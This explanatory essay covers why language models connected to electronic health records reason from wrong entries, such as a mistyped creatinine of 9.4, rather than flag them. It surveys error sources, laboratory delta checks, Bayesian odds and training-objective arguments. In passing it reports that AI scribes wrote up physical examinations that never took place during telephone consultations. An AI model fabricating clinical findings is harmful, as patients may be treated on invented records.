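# Why language models reason from wrong patient-record data instead of flagging it

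## Patient records, language models and how wrong data gets in

A patient record is the collection of notes, measurements, diagnoses and prescriptions that a health service stores about one person, mostly in electronic form. Hospitals have begun to connect these records to large language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply, so that clinicians can ask for a summary or a dose check without reading the whole chart. Some entries in these records are wrong, which here means untrue of the patient, whatever the cause. A model tends to treat a wrong entry as fact and reason from it, whereas a careful colleague might stop and ask whether it can be right. Flagging an entry means telling the user that it is doubtful, before or instead of reasoning from it.

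### From chart to text

*Electronic Health Records*, the US government's introduction to the subject, lists progress notes, vital signs, medical histories, diagnoses, medications, allergies, radiology images, laboratory results and billing data among the contents of a record. Some of this is stored in labelled fields (a value, a unit, a date), but much of it is prose. Clinicians write a new note for each encounter, and different authors write separate notes, so the prose is organized by date and author rather than by illness. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covers every note that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The median record held 4,285 words, the mean was 16,826, and the longest held about 6.6 million.

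Before a language model can use the labelled fields, software has to write them out as text. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) shows a simple version, with lines such as "Creatinine: 1.4 mg/dL" and "Pain Score: 6" followed by the doctor's note on a 67-year-old man with chest pain. *PORTER* (2026) gives a fuller example for a synthetic one-month-old, in which every measurement has a date, most have a unit, and laboratory results have a tag such as "low" or "high". The body temperature, 98.4, has no unit, so a reader has to infer Fahrenheit. Neither example shows how a value was entered, so a reading that a laboratory machine uploaded would look the same as one that somebody typed.

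A model's context is all the text it gets before it answers, including both the record and the request. Contexts have a maximum size, and whole records often exceed it. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) cites raw exports of 800,000 lines for a single patient. Software therefore selects which parts of the record the model gets. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a study at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, the model GPT-4.1 chose among tools that fetch parts of the record, but long, repetitive data still risked overflowing the context.

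Developers train a language model in two stages, which are normally both over by the time a hospital connects the model to a record. In pretraining, they run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Most of its medical knowledge comes from this stage. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. The model may have learned a lot about kidneys in training, but its only information about this patient's kidneys is in the context.

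### What clinicians ask a model to do

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of everyday use. It analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users at Duke University's health system gave to a system named Scout over 11 months. Users most often asked for summaries (40.4% of tasks), followed by finding a particular fact (15.9%), drafting or rewriting text (15.7%), evaluating or deriving something from the record (14.7%), and pulling data into a structured form (10.9%). Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) mentions diagnosis suggestions among other uses of language models. Software that offers clinicians diagnoses, warnings or treatment suggestions for a particular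 patient is called decision support.

Wrong entries can affect the earlier kinds of use as well as the last. A summary passes them on in condensed form to a reader who may not open the original notes.

Scout's users choose how far back to search a patient's record. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out searches of a patient's entire history and set a two-year limit instead. Yeh and colleagues report that an all-time search had cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. A narrower window costs less, but it can exclude the older values that would show a new one to be out of line.

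### How wrong entries get in

The nearest thing to an overall count comes from a survey of patients. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients of three US health systems in 2017. Of 22,889 who had read at least one of their visit notes, 21.1% had found what they took to be a mistake, and 42.3% of those called it serious. One patient's notes recorded a lung cancer that the patient had never had. The 21.1% figure is uncertain because only about a fifth of the people invited replied and nobody checked the reported mistakes against the facts. It also depends partly on how much people read, rising from 9.9% among those who had read a single note to 27% among those who had read four or more. But patients cannot see most errors in laboratory values or drug doses, which would make the figure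 too low.

Some wrong entries are copying errors. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared glucose readings that meters at the Royal Melbourne Hospital uploaded to a server in late 2019 with the values nurses wrote on paper charts. Of 4,391 readings, 13% had a different value on the chart. A little over half of those differed by at least 0.4 mmol/L (about 7 mg/dL), the researchers' threshold for a discrepancy that could matter clinically. Electronic charts can also contain these errors when people type in the values. *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* (Sowan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.1% of 2,985 glucose values in an intensive care unit's electronic flow sheet were wrong, the worst of them by 110 mg/dL.

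Dictation also introduces errors, because speech software substitutes words that sound alike or drops words. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes from 2016 with the original recordings. The software's raw output had 7.4 errors per 100 words. It changed one patient's age from 17 to 70, and the transplant drug Rapamune to verapamil, a heart drug. Professional transcriptionists and then the signing physicians reduced the rate to 0.3, but 7.8% of the signed notes still had at least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care. In one case the software dropped "as needed" from an oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. When doctors dictate straight into the record, no transcriptionist checks the text.

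A misplaced decimal point or an extra zero changes a value tenfold, but the result still looks like a valid number. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a US case in which a transcription service turned 8 units of insulin into 80 in a discharge summary, and the patient died. One patient surveyed by Bell and colleagues had been advised to end a pregnancy on the grounds that the gestational sac measured 25 mm with no visible embryo, but the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. Missing units can cause similarly large errors. Some laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, and the two scales differ by a factor of about 88. If a number loses its unit when it moves between systems, it can end up badly wrong even though nobody mistyped a digit.

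Copying a previous note forward is so common that it hardly counts as misconduct. In the Pennsylvania data, Steinkamp and colleagues marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and found that 50.1% of all the text was repeated. Slightly less than half of the repeated text came from a different author's note. Most of it is presumably true, and clinicians copy for a sensible reason, to keep important facts in view. But copying also multiplies mistakes, until there are too many copies to correct. It also makes repetition weaker evidence that a statement is true. Six notes that mention a penicillin allergy may come from six conversations with the patient or from one misheard sentence, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

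Other entries are accurate but belong to a different patient. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) searched a large health system's logs for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled within 30 minutes and promptly re-entered for a different patient. Among 21.4 million orders in 2018 they found 11,537 such events, roughly one in 1,900. The count covers orders rather than notes, and only errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many misfiled entries remain in the wrong record. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a Swiss physician describes clicking on a patient's name and later noticing that the screen still showed the previous patient's record. Faulty data transfer can have the same result without anyone entering data by hand. Systems that exchange data have to match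 records belonging to the same person, and *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that about 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates and warns that one patient's data can overwrite another's.

A newer source of wrong data is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found scribes that wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. People also sometimes falsify records, for instance to hide a missed observation or to obtain a prescription. Tampering differs from everything above because whoever does it has a reason to make the entry look plausible, which matters for detection.

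### A creatinine of 9.4

In an invented case, a 60-year-old man weighs 72 kg, and his record shows three creatinine readings of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. The laboratory measures a fourth sample at 0.94, but someone enters it as 9.4. His urea and potassium, which usually also rise when kidneys fail that badly, are normal.

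A doctor now wants to give him a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, and asks a model for the dose. The usual first step is to estimate how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, for which many dosing guides rely on the Cockcroft-Gault formula (this is the version for men):

$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight (kg)}}{72 \times \text{creatinine (mg/dL)}}$$

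The true value gives (80 × 72) / (72 × 0.94), or about 85 mL/min, and many such drugs need no adjustment at that level. The entered value gives (80 × 72) / (72 × 9.4), or about 8.5 mL/min, and doctors generally speak of kidney failure below 15. A model that starts from 9.4 will therefore do the arithmetic correctly but recommend a much smaller dose or a different drug. If the drug is an antibiotic for a serious infection, the man gets too little of it. The opposite error, a true 9.4 entered as 0.94, would give a patient in kidney failure a full dose that the body cannot get rid of.

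The formula also assumes that creatinine is steady, so a model shouldn't simply put the new number into it even if creatinine really did jump from 0.9 to 9.4. Whether or not the entry is correct, the model should point out that the latest creatinine is ten times the earlier ones and doesn't fit the other kidney values, and that someone should check or repeat the test before anybody works out a dose.

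### Wrong entries and hallucinations

The creatinine of 9.4 is in the record, and the model reproduced it accurately. This differs from hallucination, the best-known failure of language models, in which the model invents content.

The difference matters in practice because the common defence against hallucination is to tie the output to the record. Scout attaches a citation to every claim, and clicking it opens the source note or data point. Yeh and colleagues report that a manual review of 187 of its claims in an earlier trial found no fabricated content. That is a good result for hallucination, but it doesn't show whether the entries themselves were right. A citation for the man's creatinine would open the entry with 9.4 in it, so the claim would pass even though the entry is wrong.

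Some other mistakes aren't hallucinations either. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread narrative descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke caught it before clinical use and then prohibited dose calculations throughout Scout. The model had mishandled a correct record, the reverse of the creatinine case. A ban on calculations would stop a model from working out the man's clearance, but it could still report a creatinine of 9.4 in a summary.

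A hallucination can also become wrong data in the record. If an AI scribe invents an examination during a telephone call, that is a hallucination. Once a clinician signs the note, the invented examination becomes a wrong entry, and the next model receives it in the same form as the findings of a real examination.

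## What makes an entry recognisable as wrong

A false entry looks the same as a true one, so a reader who has only the record can judge an entry only by comparing it with other entries or with general medical knowledge. An entry that fits badly with either is an anomaly. There is reason to doubt it, but many anomalies turn out to be real findings. An error is an entry that is false of the patient, and many errors look normal.

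### Five kinds of wrong entry

An oxygen saturation of 104% is physically impossible, because saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Most measurements have no such sharp boundary. *Machine Learning Prediction of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia From Electronic Health Records* used published limits for values compatible with human life, but these existed for only a few blood tests, such as potassium (1.3 to 9.0 mmol/L) and sodium (100 to 191 mmol/L). Researchers who clean hospital data also disagree about vital signs. *Identification and Prediction of Clinical Phenotypes in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* accepted pulse rates from 30 to 250 beats per minute, whereas *Leveraging machine learning and rule extraction for enhanced transparency*, which used emergency department data, accepted 0 to 350. A patient with a severe heart conduction fault can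 have a pulse of 28, which the first range would exclude as an error. A pulse of zero is even harder to classify, because a monitor may show it when a sensor falls off or when the heart stops.

Other values are possible but contradict the rest of the record, as the creatinine of 9.4 does. A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a surgical note records the amputation of a patient's left leg, and a later examination note records normal pulses in both feet. A clinician may have filled in the examination from a template, or the surgical note may belong to another patient. Counting how often each version appears doesn't show which is wrong, because clinicians copy text from earlier notes into later ones.

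Claims can also contradict medical knowledge. A note that a patient with a penicillin allergy may take amoxicillin "because it isn't a penicillin" gives a reason that is false for any patient. A positive pregnancy test in a man is harder to judge. It may be a sample mix-up, but some testicular tumours produce the hormone that the test detects, so dismissing the result could delay a cancer diagnosis. Medical knowledge also changes. Doctors once avoided beta-blockers in heart failure and now prescribe them for it, so an old warning against them may have been correct when it was written.

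An entry may name a test, sign or disease that does not exist. If a note records a "positive Orrick-Velden sign" (an invented name), a reader can notice only that the name is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is weak evidence of an error, because medicine is full of rare syndromes, local abbreviations and new drugs. For example, the term COVID-19 would not appear in training text that ended in 2019, so a model trained on that text would have about as much reason to doubt the term as to doubt the Orrick-Velden sign.

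The remaining kind of wrong entry is false but plausible. Suppose the man's fourth blood sample really came from another patient with healthy kidneys, and his record now shows a creatinine of 1.0. The record would read exactly the same if the value were his own. A model or doctor who has only the record could therefore flag the false value only by also flagging a true one, along with every other ordinary result in the chart. Failing to flag such an entry is not the model's fault, because only new information, such as a repeat test or a conversation with the patient, can expose it. Tests of AI systems so far as they plant errors therefore use ones that leave some trace. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses impossible values, inconsistent records and demographic conflicts.

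Whether a wrong entry can be recognised also depends on how much of the record the reader has. A model given only the latest creatinine could still remark that 9.4 is very high, but it would have little reason to suspect a typing error. In that case, the fault is in how the context was selected.

### Weighing an error against an unusual truth

Once an entry looks odd, the reader has to decide whether an error or an unusual truth is the likelier explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, compares how often each would produce the findings:

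$$\frac{P(\text{slip} \mid \text{findings})}{P(\text{true rise} \mid \text{findings})} = \frac{P(\text{slip}) \times P(\text{findings} \mid \text{slip})}{P(\text{true rise}) \times P(\text{findings} \mid \text{true rise})}$$

The findings here are a tenfold jump in creatinine together with normal urea and potassium. The following rates are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a decimal slip of this sort occurs in 1 of 10,000 entries, and a true tenfold rise is equally common. After a slip, urea and potassium are normal, because the man's kidneys are healthy. After a true rise, suppose that both are normal in only 1 of 100 cases, so that a true rise with normal urea and potassium occurs in 1 of 1,000,000 entries. Then

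$$\frac{1/10{,}000 \times 1}{1/10{,}000 \times 1/100} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

The odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a slip, a probability of about 99%. The creatinine result alone would give even odds, so all the evidence for a slip comes from the two normal results.

Now suppose the entry were 1.4. Creatinine often rises that far, for example when a patient is dehydrated. If 1 in 100 entries shows a true rise of this size and 1 in 10,000 is a normal result mistyped as 1.4, the odds are 100 to 1 that the value is true. Typing errors are equally common in both cases, but real patients often have a creatinine of 1.4 and almost never have one of 9.4 with normal urea and potassium.

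Whether to flag an entry depends on the possible harm as well as the odds of an error. A check is worth making when $p \times H > C$, where $p$ is the probability that the entry is wrong, $H$ is the harm the check would prevent if it is, and $C$ is the burden of the check. For the entry of 9.4, the harm need only be slightly greater than the burden of a repeat blood test. For 1.4, it has to be about a hundred times that burden, which it might be before a dose of a very toxic drug but not in a routine summary.

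### Range limits and delta checks

Clinical laboratories already use software to make this kind of judgement. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that release a result without human review only if it passes every rule. A range limit stops a result outside a set interval. A delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one. Laboratories can add consistency checks on related tests, such as the ratio of urea to creatinine.

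Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, worked out delta limits for a Barcelona hospital. They calculated the change between consecutive results as

$$D = \frac{\text{current result} - \text{previous result}}{\text{previous result}} \times 100\%$$

and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes in inpatients. For creatinine this allowed anything from a 25% fall to a 40% rise. A jump from 0.9 to 9.4 is a rise of 944%. But a change from 0.9 to 1.4 is a rise of 56%, so the check would stop that result too, although on the illustrative rates it is almost certainly true. Percentile limits of this kind pick out a tenth of the results for each test, however few of them are wrong.

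Laboratories mainly want delta checks to find samples that carry the wrong patient's name. This works only for tests whose results vary more between people than within one person over time. Rimac and colleagues express this as an index of individuality, the variation within a person divided by the variation between people, and recommend tests with a low index, generally below 0.6. Creatinine has an index of 0.27 (4.4% divided by 16.2%) and potassium 0.74, so a stranger's potassium is more likely than a stranger's creatinine to pass for the patient's own. Consistent with this, 10 of the 12 mislabelled samples in the Barcelona results broke the creatinine limits and 6 broke the potassium limits. When Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro combined the limits for several tests, they detected all 43 faulty reports in their collection, most of which came from samples contaminated with fluid from a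 drip. But laboratory staff had already noticed all of these errors, so the collection included none of the kind that staff miss.

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the errors themselves. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, took about 8,000 pairs of results for each of five blood tests from hospital patients in Calgary and swapped some of the second results between patients. Most of the delta checks they tried flagged fewer than 20% of the swaps. The best one, for creatinine, flagged 82.8%, but it also flagged half of the correct results. If 1 sample in 1,000 is mislabelled, only about one in 600 of its flags would be a real mix-up. Ovens and Naugler put the share of correct flags at 12% for the same rate of mislabelling, but they calculated it by combining the highest detection rate, from one check, with the lowest false-alarm rate,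 from another.

Working laboratories report similar results. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 4,505 testing episodes with delta alerts from 49 laboratories. Staff found a mislabelled sample in 12 of them (0.3%) and any testing problem in about 5%. Many of the other alerts reflected real changes in the patient or the effects of treatment. Ford (2015), reporting on the same study, adds that 23.8% of the testing problems were in the previous sample, although staff checked the current one 36 times as often. So a reader who always suspects the newer of two conflicting entries will sometimes blame the correct one.

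Wrong entries are easier to recognise when several test results are checked together. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes methods that detect odd combinations of results even when no single value breaks a limit. In an experiment reviewed in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024), 50 laboratory professionals judged whether samples came from the right patient with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the best program. However, half of those samples were swapped, and real mix-ups are far rarer. *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* assumed that 1 sample in 200 was mislabelled. At that rate, at most 1.9% of the flags from ordinary delta checks were right. The figure was 41.7% for a neural network that used eight common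 blood tests together, at a setting that missed half of the mislabelled samples.

Statistical methods can detect some false values that clinicians accept as plausible. When fluid from a drip dilutes a blood sample, the low haemoglobin can be mistaken for anaemia. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used machine learning to review inpatients' past blood counts and estimated that about 2% of sets of three counts included such a sample. At two institutions in 2024, 2,376 potentially unnecessary transfusions followed these samples. Other errors still go undetected. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) cite a rate of about 1 mislabelled sample in 1,000, call it a probable underestimate, and expect that their own hospital data contain cases nobody recognised.

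None of these checks catches a mistake made after the laboratory has released the result. For example, a nurse or doctor may mistype 0.94 as 9.4 in another part of the record after the laboratory's software has passed the correct value.

### Rare but real findings

A reader who has learned to distrust odd values can wrongly dismiss a true one. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* describes how this happens in a primary-care database, where most people are healthy and standard methods for finding outliers pick out the few who are ill. The alternative it proposes has risks too. If a value lies outside the normal range, the software first tries moving the decimal point, so that a blood pressure of 9 becomes 90, and deletes the value if it is still too extreme. Applied to creatinine, such a rule would correctly change the man's 9.4 to 0.94, but it would also do this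 to a patient whose kidneys had failed, removing the most important fact in that patient's record.

The odds that an entry is wrong also depend on the patient. For somebody on dialysis, a creatinine of 9.4 is unremarkable. In a trial described by Lorde and colleagues, a program flagged 217 samples in a working laboratory as possible mix-ups. The researchers looked up 23 of the patients and found that dialysis and other facts about them explained most of the flags. A model that receives the laboratory values without the note about dialysis could easily make the same mistake.

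When a laboratory result is so extreme that the patient may need urgent treatment, Rimac and colleagues recommend that a person review it and report it to the clinician immediately, even if some doubts remain. A model can do something similar by reporting the value, explaining why it is doubtful and saying what would need to happen if it were true. Correcting or omitting the value without comment would prevent the clinician from deciding whether to act on it.

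### Missing data

A finding that nobody recorded misleads a reader who takes the gap for a normal result, but it leaves no wrong entry to flag. If a note on a breathless patient doesn't mention coughing up blood, the patient may not have coughed any up, or nobody may have asked.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured the consequences for six clinical calculators. One of them, HEART, scores patients with chest pain as low risk (0 to 3 points), moderate risk (4 to 6) or high risk (7 or more). Up to 2 points depend on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. If a note supports 2 points but gives no troponin result, the total could be from 2 to 4, so the risk may be low or moderate and somebody needs to find out the troponin result. If everything else is on record and adds up to 0, the risk is low whatever the troponin result.

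A system that worked out these ranges and asked a simulated clinician only about gaps that could change the category classified 99.4% of 1,200 synthetic emergency cases correctly. When it instead treated missing findings as normal, its accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. Those figures don't estimate the rate in ordinary practice, because Vera Zúñiga constructed the cases so that half of the notes left the category open. Real notes have large gaps too. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle the category, and for HEART the share was 13%.

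Language models can avoid this mistake. When Claude Opus 5.5 could question the simulated clinician, and the clinician always answered correctly, it placed only 0.1% of patients too low. But MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of medical calculation for language models, treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal, so a model can score well on it by making the same assumption.

Missing results would also change the odds in the creatinine case, where the odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a slip depended on normal urea and potassium. If nobody had measured them, a slip and a true rise would be equally likely at the illustrative rates, and a reader who assumed both were normal would be far too confident that the kidneys were healthy. Data cleaning can create such gaps. The COVID-19 study replaced pulse rates outside its accepted range with blanks, so anyone using the cleaned data would find no reading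 for a patient whose pulse really had fallen to 28.

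## What next-word training teaches a model to do with its input

The man's earlier results and his normal urea and potassium give good reason to doubt the creatinine of 9.4. According to a popular explanation, language models reason from such values anyway because pretraining only teaches them to predict text, so they learn to continue from whatever they receive. Much of this is true, but how much it explains depends on the details.

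### The training objective

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short runs of digits. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining searches for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the training text, and $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it. So $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and the minus sign turns it into a penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half, and about 13.3 bits if it gave 1 in 10,000.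 Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the weights that minimise the sum also make the whole text most probable.

A model's average penalty over many documents is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a certain kind of passage continues one way in 95 documents out of 100 and another way in the other 5. A model that gives these continuations 95% and 5% has an average penalty of 0.29 bits. A model that gives them 99.9% and 0.1% has an average penalty of 0.50 bits, because its penalty in each of the rare cases is about 10 bits. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to estimate how rare the second continuation is rather than to rule it out.

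### The argument from the objective

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Training scores each prediction against the text that came next, and never checks whether that text was true.
2. In ordinary documents, the text after a wrong entry treats the entry as true.
3. Text in which a clinician notices a wrong entry and corrects it is rare.
4. So the best prediction after a wrong entry is text that carries on from it.

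Suppose that after a jump in creatinine like the man's, the writers of 95 documents in 100 go on to discuss kidney failure and the other 5 request a repeat test. A well-trained model would give that request a probability of 5%. But if the software always picks the most probable continuation, the model's output will never include the request. A practice that is uncommon among clinicians could therefore disappear from the model's answers.

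### Surprise and error

The formula has no term for truth, but it covers every token in the document, including the wrong entry, so the model has to predict that entry before it predicts what comes after. Researchers call the penalty on a single token its surprisal. After readings of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, a good model would give most of the probability to values near 1. If it gave 9.4 a probability of 1 in 10,000, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a value with a probability of 1 in 10.

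During training, this penalty adjusts the weights so that 9.4 becomes slightly more probable after such readings. Once a hospital is using the model, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still compute a probability for every token in the record, but the software needs only the prediction for the first word of the answer and normally discards the rest. The 9.4 remains in the text from which the model predicts its answer. Nothing in the training objective makes the model comment later on a token to which it gave a low probability. The model will write "this value looks wrong" only if those words are a probable continuation, which depends on how often similar documents in the training data remarked on odd values.

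Flagging every surprising token would be a poor way to find errors anyway. The date of birth of somebody under 90 could be any of about 33,000 days, so without other clues it has a surprisal of about 15 bits, more than the 9.4, and it is usually correct. A stranger's creatinine of 1.0 in the man's record would be wrong but hardly surprising.

The reason is that surprisal depends on the combined probability of every way an entry could have arisen, whereas judging whether it is an error requires comparing those probabilities. At the illustrative rates used earlier, decimal slips and true tenfold rises each account for 1 entry in 10,000, so together they give the 9.4 a probability of 2 in 10,000, or a surprisal of 12.3 bits. The surprisal would be the same if all of these cases were slips or if none were.

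The surprisal of the creatinine depends only on the text before it, so urea and potassium results that come later cannot affect it. Those results would also have low surprisal under a model that allowed for slips. Both are normal after every slip and after 1 in 100 true rises, so if a slip and a true rise start out equally likely, the probability that both results are normal is just over one half, or about 1 bit of surprisal. Yet together they move the odds of a slip from even to 100 to 1.

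Training favours a model that can work out whether an earlier entry is likely to be true, provided that the training text contains enough cases where the entry's truth affects what comes next. In the same example, a model that treated every 9.4 as correct would give normal urea and potassium a probability of only 1 in 100, and would incur a penalty of 6.6 bits about half the time. Its average penalty would be about 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for the model that allowed for slips.

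*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about text in general. If false statements tend to occur together, a model that recognises one can better predict the next. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of the events they were certain about as false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is modest support, because the label can also mean that the article reports that something did not happen. The researchers then trained very small models on artificial statements. The models first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true contexts from false ones. After that, they made less confident predictions following a false statement.

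But this kind of recognition doesn't lead to an objection. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to later call the Earth flat. A model that has detected the first falsehood can therefore lower its penalty by assigning the second a higher probability.

### How documents treat errors

People who notice a mistake in their writing usually delete it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that published text therefore seldom shows an error followed immediately by its correction. They tested what happens when training text does contain such corrections, using program-generated school-level maths problems so that they knew exactly which steps were wrong. They pretrained some models on perfect solutions and others on solutions with wrong steps inserted, each corrected immediately.

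The models that had seen corrections solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of perfect text. Even when the researchers inserted an error at roughly half of the steps, the models still wrote mostly correct steps and corrected the mistakes they made. Adding the corrections after pretraining, with a method that changes only a small part of the weights, did not significantly improve the results. The models were correcting their own mistakes in an artificial setting, so the result may not carry over to errors in a patient record. It still supports the idea that a model trained on text without corrections won't readily correct errors.

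Medical writing contains more corrections than most writing. Journals publish errata, textbooks tell students to repeat an implausible test, and case reports describe dangerously high potassium results that were caused by blood cells bursting in the tube. But an erratum usually appears separately from the article it corrects, so the original article still presents the error as true. A case report about a false potassium result is about the error, often from the title onwards. Because pretraining teaches a model what comes next in each kind of text, the model can learn to doubt results in a discussion of laboratory errors and still accept them in a discharge summary.

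Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how public training text treats 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. In Dolma, a large open collection, 69% of the documents that took a side on whether vaccines are linked to autism rejected the link, but 66% of those that took a side on whether magnets relieve arthritis supported the claim. So text about a falsehood often contradicts it, though not reliably. The models tended to take the same side as most of the documents. The claim that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer also had majority support, and none of the three models with open training data rejected that claim or the magnet claim.

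The wording of the question also mattered. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers rejected it. When they asked how the supposed effect worked, which assumes the claim is true, only 54% rejected it and 31% supported it. These models were small and much weaker than current ones, but the result fits the argument from the training objective, because text that answers a "how" question usually accepts what the question assumes. A doctor who asks for a dose at a creatinine of 9.4 similarly assumes that the value is correct.

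### The scarcity of real records

The argument assumes that a model has learned from what clinicians write after a wrong entry, but it may have seen very little of that writing. Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*, consider it unlikely that developers include genuine patient records in pretraining text. They did not measure this, but it is consistent with the mental health records they had two small models write. The referral letters explained to psychiatric staff what kind of drug an SSRI is, as a textbook would, and some care plans read like evidence to a court.

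Jia and colleagues found that clinicians at a Boston hospital wrote "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", 10,766 times in a public set of discharge notes. The researchers estimate that only 12 documents in the training corpus Dolma use it in that sense. Across 100 such abbreviations, frequency in the notes had almost no relation to frequency in Dolma (a correlation of 0.15).

This makes it doubtful that models learned this behaviour from the way errors spread through real charts. Published cases and exam questions are more likely sources, and they may encourage it for a different reason. Writers choose the findings, and editors check them. In an exam question, a creatinine of 9.4 is almost certainly a clue to kidney failure, and a student who answered that the decimal point was misplaced would usually get no marks. A model that has read thousands of such questions and few raw charts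 has also had little chance to learn how often errors occur, so it would gain little of the advantage calculated above for a model that allows for errors.

Adding real records to the training text can help a model read them, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the model to flag errors. In Jia and colleagues' test, Me-LLaMA, a model trained further on hospital notes, interpreted 84% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 61% for the model it started from. But half of the text in the Pennsylvania notes repeated earlier notes. Training text like that would contain many errors carried forward and probably few corrected.

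Corrections have become more common in one kind of training text, the examples written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of examples that developers use in post-training. In five ordinary collections, at least half of the examples had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Some of these words only mark a contrast, and the corrections concern the model's own working. The counts don't show whether a model that has learned to reconsider its own steps also becomes more likely to doubt a patient's chart.

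### How attention copies a value

Even a model that had learned about slips would still have a strong tendency to repeat the entry, because copying is one of the most useful things it learns. The mechanism is attention, the part of the network that lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones. At every position the model computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to that point, and combines the values according to how well they match:

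$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}$$

The product $q_t \cdot k_s$ is large when the query and key match, $d$ is the length of those lists, and the weights $a_{t,s}$ add up to 1. A large model does this in many parallel units, called heads, in each layer.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described how heads in small models work together to copy text. One head marks each position with the token just before it. A head in a later layer, which they named an induction head, finds positions whose mark matches the current token and raises the probability that the token at those positions comes next. Suppose a model is summarising the man's record and has just written "creatinine". In the record, "creatinine" also comes just before 9.4, so the induction head raises the probability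 of 9.4. It does the same for the earlier readings, so the model needs other heads, which respond to dates or to a word such as "latest", to choose among the readings. Heads in today's large models often have less distinct roles, but they still copy.

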